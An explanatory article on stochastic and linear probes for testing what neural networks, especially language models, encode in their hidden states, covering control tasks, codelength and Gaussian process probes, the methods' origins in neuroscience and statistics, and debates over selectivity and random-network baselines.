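# Stochastic probes for testing what neural networks know, and how they compare with linear probes

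## What are stochastic probes and linear probes, and what do they test?

A probe tests what information a neural network holds. Most often, a researcher records the network's internal activity on many inputs, trains a small separate classifier on the recordings, and checks whether it can predict some property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A linear probe uses the simplest such classifier, which multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a prediction. A stochastic probe uses random draws as part of the measurement. For example, the researcher may train the classifier on random labels for comparison, or add random noise to the network and watch its output. Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose answers may not accurately reflect the information inside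 them.

### Layers, hidden states and frozen networks

A neural network computes in stages, or layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it with weights learned in training, and passes the result on. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model maps each token to a list of numbers, and the layers revise that list one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

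Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, express the hidden state at layer ℓ as a running total:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's state separately. In models that generate text, attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens. In "What is the capital of France?", the state at the question mark can therefore contain information about France, but the state at "What" can't. This makes the choice of token as important as the choice of layer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses a "fact probe" on the state at the token that names an entity, to test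 whether the model has retrieved a fact about it. It also uses an "answer probe" on the state at the last token of the query, to test whether the model has worked out the final answer.

During probing, researchers freeze the network's weights and train only the probe. If they trained the network too, the training could add the information, and a good score would not show that the original network contained it.

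### How to build a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states separate right answers about capital cities from wrong ones. To collect activations, the researcher first feeds the model "What is the capital of Spain? Madrid" and stores the hidden state at the last token, then does the same with "Lisbon" and with questions about many other countries. The researcher labels each stored state h with y = 1 if the answer was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. *LUMOS* (2026) builds its dataset this way, with one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

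Next comes the fit. The probe has the form

p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights (0.5, −1) and b = −1. The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the predicted probability is about 0.73.

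Fitting means finding the w and b that give high probability to the true labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) minimises a standard objective, the average of −log p(true label) plus a penalty α‖w‖² that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty is there because a hidden state can have thousands of numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit chance patterns in a small data set.

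The last step is to score the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used to fit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) works with states from step-by-step reasoning, and states from the same reasoning chain are strongly correlated. It therefore divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four, so that no probe is tested on states from a chain used to train it. To choose a layer, *LUMOS* fits a separate probe at every layer, picks the best on a development set, and only then uses the test set.

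A good held-out score means that a flat boundary through the space of hidden states separates the two classes reasonably well. A nonlinear probe lets the boundary bend by replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function, usually a small neural network. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), for instance, takes a 768-number vector for each sentence from each of 12 frozen layers and trains a two-layer network with 384 hidden units on it. Such a probe can detect a property that holds when exactly one of two numbers is positive, which no single weighted sum can do. It can also compute more of the property itself, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

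According to Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, one reason to restrict a probe to weighted sums comes from neuroscience, where many researchers think a linear readout best imitates what the next brain region could extract. But they point out that most layer-to-layer transformations in language networks are nonlinear, so the next layer may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

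### Three senses of "know"

A researcher who says a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France might mean any of three things.

The fact may be *decodable*, meaning that a classifier applied to the model's hidden state gives a high score after "What is the capital of France? Paris" and a low score after the same question followed by "London". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. It also requires that the classifier was not trained on this particular fact, because otherwise the knowledge might be in the probe rather than the model.

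The fact may be *used*, meaning that the network's computation depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then copies a hidden state from the first run into the second. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state carried information that affects the model's output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the method with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A researcher can also erase the direction that a probe has found and check whether the model's answers get worse. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the fact, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

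Finally, the model may *express* the fact, for example by answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Whether it does depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small language models the capitals of fictional countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Two models learned the same facts from the same sentences, and both could complete those sentences almost perfectly. But when given the prompt "- Capital of X:", one model produced the right city 0.0% of the time and the other 97.7%. The only difference was that the second model had earlier seen other facts in five phrasings. Replacing a single hidden state in the failing model, the one just before the answer, with the state from the familiar phrasing raised its accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%, which shows that it had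 already learned the facts.

Much larger models show a similar gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the original surrounding text, but without extra reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall 25–33% of them across rephrased and reversed questions. Both measurements use the models' answers rather than their hidden states, so the study compares what models express under easy and hard conditions.

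Researchers disagree about whether decodability alone counts as knowledge. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, argues that it does, because a system knows whatever it makes easier to predict. He imagines a box that solves hard logic puzzles but writes its solutions in two nonsense words. A simple decoder can recover the solutions, so the box has done the useful work. On this view it does not matter whether the network uses the information, since someone may later adapt the network to another purpose. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard because a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe cannot distinguish these from information the network uses. Much of the disagreement depends on the purpose of probing. Decodability is enough to show what could be extracted from a network, but it cannot explain why the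 model gave a particular answer.

### What "stochastic probe" means

The term "stochastic probe" has no agreed meaning in interpretability research. The probing chapter in Barez and colleagues' survey defines linear and nonlinear probes and several ways of checking them, but has no category called "stochastic probes". Researchers also use the word "probe" itself loosely. For example, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses it for training a language model with random rewards.

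"Stochastic probing" is also an established term in optimisation theory, for a problem unrelated to reading information out of a neural network. *A Stochastic Probing Problem with Applications* (Gupta and Nagarajan, 2013) considers a set of items, each of which is "active" with a known probability. One can find out whether an item is active only by inspecting it, and there are limits on which items one may inspect and which one may keep. In one example, a dating agency can estimate whether two users are compatible but learns the truth only by sending them on a date, and users give up after a certain number of failures. The goal is to choose the dates that produce the most matches on average. Theorists still work on the problem, for example in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026).

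The working definition here is a test of a network's knowledge in which random draws are part of the measurement itself. The randomness can enter in five places:

- Researchers can assign the labels at random and see how well a probe memorises them, which is the control task described in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*.
- They can draw the probe's weights from a probability distribution and so work with many classifiers instead of one, as Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) do in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*.
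- They can hide randomly chosen sets of neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state, and see how well a probe manages with the rest.
- They can add random numbers to the network's activations or weights and watch how the output changes; *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) perturbs the attention and MLP outputs of every layer.
- They can draw many answers to the same question from a language model and study their distribution, as the "Stochastic Variation" mode of *LLMbench* (2026) does by sending one prompt between three and twenty times.

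Training an ordinary probe also involves chance, for instance in which examples land in the test set, but this randomness is incidental. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains linear probes on a random 80% of its data and tests them on the rest, with the random seed fixed at 42. Another seed would change the score slightly, but not what it measures. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating a probe across seeds and splits to check that its result is stable, which doesn't turn it into a stochastic probe. A control task, by contrast, depends on its random labels, because with the real labels it would just be the original task.

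### The statistics behind the tests

The *prior* is a distribution that describes how plausible each classifier is before any labelled examples are available, and the *posterior* is the updated distribution afterwards. Suppose there are only two classifiers, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. A gives the first example's label a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.3. The update multiplies each classifier's prior probability by the probability it gave the label, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A's posterior probability is therefore (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

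*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if "yes" is 90% likely. *Mutual information* is how much entropy drops when you learn something else. If both answers start out equally likely and seeing the hidden state always makes one of them 90% likely, the hidden state carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label. A network cannot create information about its input, so the raw text always has at least as much mutual information with the label as any hidden state computed from it. Hewitt concludes that mutual information is a poor foundation for probing, because it doesn't measure how much easier the network has made it to extract the label.

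*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2, then five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is useful when one class is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 17% of the states from one model were positive, so a probe that always predicted "negative" would have an accuracy of 83% but an AUROC of 0.5.

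Any quantity that comes from random draws also has a sampling error. For a proportion p estimated from n independent draws, the standard error is

sqrt(p(1−p)/n)

If a model answers "Paris" in 80 of 100 draws, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.80, with a standard error of sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. At the same proportion, the error would be 0.14 with the eight responses per question that Calderon and colleagues collected, and 0.013 with the 1,000 that Gekhman and colleagues collected. The formula is unreliable when the proportion is close to 0 or 1. For example, zero correct answers in 1,000 draws gives an error of zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The formula also covers only random sampling error, so collecting more answers doesn't correct for a badly worded question.

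### Stochastic and linear at once

A probe can be linear, stochastic, both or neither, because "linear" describes the form of the classifier and "stochastic" describes whether the measurement includes random draws.

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One fitted set of weights | A probability distribution over sets of weights |
| Nonlinear | One fitted small neural network | The same small network, compared with a copy trained on random labels |

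The probes of Wang and colleagues are both stochastic and linear. Their paper presents the method as an extension of linear probing. It places a normal prior on the weights and updates it with labelled examples to get a posterior. Each draw of the weights gives a linear function of the rescaled hidden state, which then passes through the usual sigmoid. The natural comparison is an ordinary linear probe on the same hidden states, because the two differ only in randomness. A neural network probe would also differ in being nonlinear. Noise injection and output sampling use no classifier, so the distinction between linear and nonlinear probes doesn't apply to them, and comparing them with a linear probe raises the question of whether the two methods measure the same sense of "know".

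## Where did stochastic probing come from?

Stochastic probing has no single founder. Its methods came from neuroscience, psychology, survey statistics and early work on neural networks, and most of the people who devised them were working on other problems. Similar methods can arise independently, so similarity alone doesn't show that one method led to another, but a citation is good evidence that it did.

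### Random stimuli and brain decoders

Neuroscientists use white-noise analysis, also called reverse correlation, to find out what a neuron in the visual system responds to. Hand-picked images, such as bars and spots, only test guesses that the scientists have already made, so they show the animal thousands of patterns of random light and dark pixels. They record when the neuron fires and average the patterns that came just before it fired. Pixels that don't matter average out to grey, leaving an estimate of the neuron's receptive field, the pattern of light that drives it.

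If pattern x₁ produced y₁ spikes, pattern x₂ produced y₂, and so on, the average is

(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … )

For example, a neuron might receive input from only two pixels. The pattern (1, 0.2) produces two spikes, (0.9, −0.6) produces one, and (−0.5, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0.1) produce none. The average pattern, weighted by spike count, is (2.9/3, −0.2/3), or about (0.97, −0.07), which suggests that the neuron responds to light in the first pixel but not the second. A real experiment would need far more than four patterns.

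The mathematics goes back to Norbert Wiener, who in 1958 described an unknown nonlinear system by a series of increasingly complex terms. In 1965 Lee and Schetzen found how to estimate the leading terms by correlating the system's output with a white-noise input, and within a few years several groups were applying the technique to nervous systems. In 1996 Ahumada applied a version called "classification images" to human vision. A viewer decides which of two signals a noisy image contains, and the experimenter averages the noise separately for each answer to see which parts of the image influenced the decision.

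Researchers have since applied both techniques to artificial networks, citing the neuroscience. In 2014, *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* used random patterns to map the receptive fields of trained artificial neurons. It averaged the patterns that produced more than 75% of a neuron's maximum response and subtracted the average of those that produced less than 25%.

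Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried the approach on modern image classifiers. They fed one million random images to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. For 0 to 7, the averages looked like the digits. Borji and Lin used all ten averages as templates and classified each real test image by the template it matched best, which got 25.8% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, produced averages that looked nothing like digits, yet its templates got 47.6% right, so the averages that people can recognise are not always the more informative ones.

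The method did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best templates were 0.18% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the network they came from had assigned no random images to 564 of the categories. Random pixels rarely look like anything in particular, so the method needs a great many random images when a classifier has many categories.

Borji and Lin point out that the average from white-noise analysis, once corrected for correlated stimuli, is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit of a linear model. Like a linear model, it fails to detect when a neuron responds equally to a light spot and a dark spot, because the two responses cancel out in the average. Borji and Lin recommend the method mainly for systems whose internals researchers can't access. With full access to a network, a researcher can instead search for the image that activates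 a neuron most, which Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call the most prominent approach to interpreting single neurons. Researchers still use white-noise analysis on simulated brains. In 2025, *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* applied it to a model of the visual cortex, using 100,000 random images.

Current tests that add noise inside a language model, such as causal tracing, resemble white-noise analysis. But researchers use them to find the internal states an answer depends on, whereas white-noise analysis finds the inputs a neuron responds to most strongly.

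Neuroscience also contributed the trained classifier. Between 2003 and 2008, several groups trained models to relate brain scans to what a person was seeing or reading about. Ivanova and colleagues trace the idea of probing to this work and say that several research groups brought it to artificial networks in 2016. Their account, written five years later, doesn't establish that each of those groups took the idea from brain research.

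These brain decoders work in the opposite direction to white-noise analysis, which predicts a neuron's activity from the input. Ivanova and colleagues note that the vast majority of probes for artificial networks are decoders too. Neuroscientists also ran into a problem they call "decoding from the retina", which later affected probing. Everything the brain learns from an image has to pass through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could identify objects from retinal signals alone, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

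### Damaged networks

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers called connectionists built small neural networks as models of the mind, and some damaged them to imitate brain injury. One condition they imitated was deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read RIVER as "ocean". Patients who make such errors of meaning also confuse words that look alike, and they read concrete words better than abstract ones. It was unclear why these symptoms occurred together in almost every known patient.

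In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to map written words to meanings, then "lesioned" it by disabling some of its parts at random. Plaut and Shallice (1993) report in *Deep Dyslexia* that the damaged network made both visual errors and errors of meaning. A single injury to one reading system could therefore cause both kinds of error.

Later simulations retrained the damaged network on some of the words to see how fast it recovered and whether the other words improved too. This comes close to a test of what a network still knows. If practice on some words restores others, the surviving connections must have kept some information about those other words, even though the network could no longer produce them.

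Probes that hide random sets of neurons resemble these experiments, but researchers use them to find out what a language model has learned and where that knowledge is stored. The connectionists had taught their network its words, and they used the damage to explain the behaviour of patients.

### Noisy weights

A network trained on few examples can memorise them and then fail on new ones. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp proposed preventing this by limiting the information in the weights (*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*). They imagined a sender who knows the right answers and a receiver who sees only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network and then corrections to its errors. A complicated network needs fewer corrections but takes more bits to transmit, and the best network is the one that minimises the total bits for both.

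The number of bits needed to send a weight depends on how precisely the sender has to state it. In 1992, David MacKay studied how small changes to the weights of a trained network affect its outputs. Hinton and van Camp, who cite him, took the precision of the weights into account during training. They gave each weight a mean and a variance instead of a single value. A weight with a high variance takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the network's outputs noisier, so the corrections take more bits.

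Why a vague weight should be cheap isn't obvious, since the sender still has to transmit some exact number. Their answer is the "bits back" argument. It uses a prior P, which the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and a posterior Q, which the sender learns from the data:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w, rounded to a fine width t, at a cost of −log P(w) − log t. The sender then transmits the corrections.
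3. The receiver now has all the right answers, and can run the same learning algorithm to recover Q.
4. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. These amount to −log Q(w) − log t bits, which have travelled for free, so they come off the bill.

The rounding width cancels out, and the net number of bits is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over values drawn from Q. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the mean to 1. Encoding the weight then takes about 4.3 bits if its standard deviation must be 0.05, but only about 1.2 bits if it can be 0.5.

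*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits this idea to Wallace in 1990, before Hinton and van Camp. It also explains that a common form of approximate Bayesian learning minimises the total codelength, so one can read the method either as compression or as an estimate of a posterior. Hinton and van Camp's calculation was exact only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) introduced a version that works for most neural networks.

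Voita and Titov brought the method to probing in 2020, using codelength to score probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They cite Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper for the bits-back argument, and also cite Honkela and Valpola. Hinton and van Camp had penalized the codelength of the weights during training to make networks perform better on new data. Voita and Titov instead made it part of the result, because a probe's need for an elaborate set of weights suggests that the property is hard to read from the hidden states.

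Codelength probes are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, gives the same history of them from 1993 to 2020. It also cites a 2018 finding by Blier and Ollivier that using noisy weights often overestimates how many bits the data require. Predicting the labels in sequence, and training on each one after predicting it, gives a tighter estimate. Voita and Titov tried a version of each method on probes and found that both led to the same conclusions.

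The Gaussian process probes of Wang and colleagues also put a distribution over weights, but the noisy weights of 1993 influenced them indirectly at most. Wang and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's linear probes and a 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, but neither MacKay nor Hinton and van Camp. They adapt their measures of uncertainty from a 2018 study of Bayesian neural networks. They also mention a more direct forerunner from 2018, in which Been Kim and colleagues trained sets of linear probes on random resamples of the same examples. This gives a spread of classifiers without a prior.

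### From sampling towns to sampling neurons

Survey statisticians often want some units to have a better chance of selection than others. In a survey of towns, large towns may matter more to the total. Poisson sampling selects each town independently, with its own probability. This is simple, but the sample size varies randomly. With four towns and probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the sample contains two towns on average, but 3.6% of samples contain all four and 2.4% contain none.

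In 1964 Jaroslav Hájek worked out the theory of a remedy called "rejective" or conditional Poisson sampling, which keeps only samples of the desired size. In 1999 Aires published algorithms for calculating each unit's exact chance of selection under this method. Statisticians still use it, and *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) includes code for it.

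Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues brought both schemes into probing in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022). They wanted to know which neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, hold grammatical information such as tense or gender. Each of BERT's hidden states has 768 neurons, so training a separate probe for every possible set would require 2⁷⁶⁸ probes, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Instead, they trained one probe on randomly drawn sets of neurons, sampling neurons as a survey samples towns. They cite Hájek, Aires and a survey-sampling textbook for the schemes. They don't cite Hinton and Shallice, so the similarity to the damaged networks of 1991 is again a resemblance rather than a documented influence.

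Drawing repeated answers from a language model didn't require borrowing a method from elsewhere, because the model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary text generation often picks among those tokens at random.

### Linear probes and the dispute over accuracy

Linear probes have a shorter history, but they also have no single founder. In 2016 Ettinger and colleagues, Adi and colleagues, Gelderloos and Chrupała, and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio all published probes of artificial networks. Other researchers called such probes "diagnostic classifiers" or "auxiliary prediction tasks". The phrase "linear classifier probes" comes from the title of Alain and Bengio's paper. They studied networks that recognise objects in images. According to Ivanova and colleagues, they found that the classes became easier to separate with a linear boundary in deeper layers.

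Davies and Khakzar describe one argument for using linear probes on neural network classifiers. A classifier's last step is linear, so the network must have made its classes linearly separable by then. The argument is strongest for the final layer, because earlier layers don't need to make the classes linearly separable. Advocates of nonlinear probes have made this point in reply.

Probing spread quickly through language research, where linguists already had large collections of sentences labeled for parts of speech and syntax. One influential series of studies compared probe scores across the layers of BERT and concluded that the model handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, in the same order as older language software. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found that a linear transformation of hidden states could make the distances between words approximate their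 distances in a syntax tree. In *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) presents probing as a way to discover "what models know about properties of language". He admits in the preface that such exploratory work invites the objection "to what end?", since interpretability has rarely led to better systems.

By then researchers had already argued over whether high probe scores meant anything. In 2018 Zhang and Bowman compared trained networks with networks whose weights were still random, and found that probe accuracy clearly separated the two only when the probe had less training data. In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang used control tasks to show that a flexible probe could also do well on random labels. They recommended choosing probes that could not do well on such labels, which in practice often meant smaller probes.

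In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that probing should estimate the mutual information between the hidden states and the property. Any probe can only give a lower bound on this quantity, so the best probe is the one that gives the highest estimate, however complex it is. This leaves little reason to restrict the probe, but an unrestricted probe brings back the problem of decoding from the retina.

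Voita and Titov proposed codelength as a solution. They saw Zhang and Bowman's smaller data sets and Hewitt and Liang's smaller probes as indirect ways to measure effort. Codelength measures that effort in bits, so researchers no longer have to find the right probe or data set size by trial and error.

The dispute led directly to control tasks and codelength probes, but it influenced the later methods less. Stańczak and colleagues took their measure of success from Pimentel's group but set out to solve a different problem, which was that there were too many possible sets of neurons to test them all. Wang and colleagues cite both sides as "mixed views of what probing should mean", but their own complaint was that none of these methods could measure uncertainty. When a probe gave a probability of 0.5, the methods couldn't show whether the concept was fuzzy or the probe had seen too few examples.

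### Chronology

| Date | Step | Problem it was meant to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | White-noise analysis of neurons | Finding what drives a neuron without guessing in advance |
| 1964 | Hájek's theory of conditional Poisson sampling | Giving units unequal chances of selection while fixing the sample size |
| 1991 | Hinton and Shallice's damaged network | Explaining why symptoms of deep dyslexia occur together |
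| 1993 | Noisy weights of Hinton and van Camp | Stopping networks from memorising small data sets |
| 2003–2008 | Brain decoders | Reading what a person sees or thinks about from brain scans |
| 2016 | Alain and Bengio's linear probes | Seeing how separable the classes are at each layer |
| 2019 | Hewitt and Liang's control tasks | Detecting probes that memorise their labels |
| 2020 | Codelength probes of Voita and Titov | Measuring the effort behind a probe's accuracy |
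| 2022 | Latent-variable probes of Stańczak and colleagues | Locating information without a new probe for every set of neurons |
| 2022 | Causal tracing | Finding the hidden states on which a factual answer depends |
| 2023 | Gaussian process probes of Wang and colleagues | Telling a fuzzy concept from a shortage of examples |
| 2026 | Codelength probes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Judging what hidden states encode without relying on accuracy alone |

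## Does a high probe score reflect the network or the probe?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can score highly either because the network's hidden states already separate the classes or because the probe has learned the task itself from cruder information. The second can easily happen in part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. "Of" is nearly always a preposition and "table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify a word from its hidden state can memorise the word's usual tag. Testing on held-out data normally exposes memorising, but it doesn't help much here because new sentences mostly contain words that also occur in the training data.

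Researchers have used randomness in three ways to test whether a high probe score reflects the network or the probe. They train the probe on random labels, apply it to a network with random weights, or treat the probe's own weights as random and count the bits of information in them.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a part-of-speech tag drawn at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. "Dog" might become a verb, and it then counts as a verb in every sentence. The network can't have learned these invented tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang use this control task to calculate a probe's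 selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra flexibility raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random tags.

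The nonlinear probe had a clearer advantage in accuracy on a harder task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". In the control version, each word always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The nonlinear probe was 92.3% accurate on the real task, with a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which extends the linear probe to pairs of words, was 89.0% accurate, with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that the bilinear probe may be unable to find some information about syntax, and they recommend restricting nonlinear probes rather than abandoning them. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the nonlinear part-of-speech probe was still 97.2% accurate, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way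 to restrict probes, did not help on the part-of-speech task.

Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states. Subtracting the reported selectivities from the reported accuracies shows that the same kind of linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from an untrained version of the network. The first layer gives slightly better accuracy on the real tags than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that the first layer's lead may come from making words easier to identify, not from representing parts of speech better.

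This also makes selectivity an imperfect way to rank probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared a prompt-based probe with a linear and a nonlinear classifier. The prompt-based probe appeared the least selective of the three on the control task, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. That assumption fails because the labels depend on the word's identity, which hidden states contain.

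### Should a probe be as accurate as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to holding a probe back, because they see probing as a way to estimate mutual information. For a hidden state h and a property y, this is

I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y|h)

where H(y|h) is the entropy that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate H(y|h), but a probe provides an estimate. Its cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p(true label) on new examples, equals

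H(y|h) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ probe's probabilities)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(y|h). It follows that

I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − cross-entropy

and a better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth. For English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the hidden states carry an estimated 3.38 bits or more about the tag. If a weaker probe had a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits, the estimate would fall to 3.11 bits, although nothing about BERT had changed.

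Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to favour probes that are bad at memorising, because learning words is part of learning a language. They add that random tags are unlike real ones, because a control task gives each word only one tag, while an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table.

The two groups also interpret the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that the probe was combining two clues, the plural-looking ending and the word being a name, to make a distinction that ELMo itself did not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more accurate probe gives a less misleading picture of the network because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

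Pimentel and colleagues' mathematics is sound, but most researchers are asking a broader question. The problem shows in the paper's own comparison of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever the sentence. In theory, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because each state identifies its word. Yet BERT scored higher on parts of speech in only five of 11 languages, and in Turkish it scored 0.13 bits lower. The probes had too little data to extract everything that BERT's states contain. The team concludes that the field needs a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract, but doesn't attempt to provide one.

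Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that control tasks and the method of Pimentel and colleagues largely agreed in experiments on which probe to choose. Pimentel and colleagues' method subtracts the information available from a simpler baseline such as fastText. The two methods have the same error, apart from terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

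### Random networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still depend on its input, so a probe may identify words from them. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was 96.3% accurate on a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but an untrained network on top, compared with 97.2% on the first layer of the trained model. The probe reached almost the same accuracy without the part of ELMo that had learned to use context.

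Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this problem affects most interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model with random weights. They averaged its hidden states over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe used these averages to predict better than chance whether each sentence was positive or negative. This result is less surprising than the salmon study's, since an average of random word vectors can still reveal that a sentence contains "terrible".

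They propose to compare the trained network with many random ones. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to each and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. Méloux and colleagues tried the test with 20 random networks on three tasks:

- For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences. Linear probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers showed a growing advantage.
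- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and kept its trained word embeddings in the random versions. The last layers of the trained model beat these versions.

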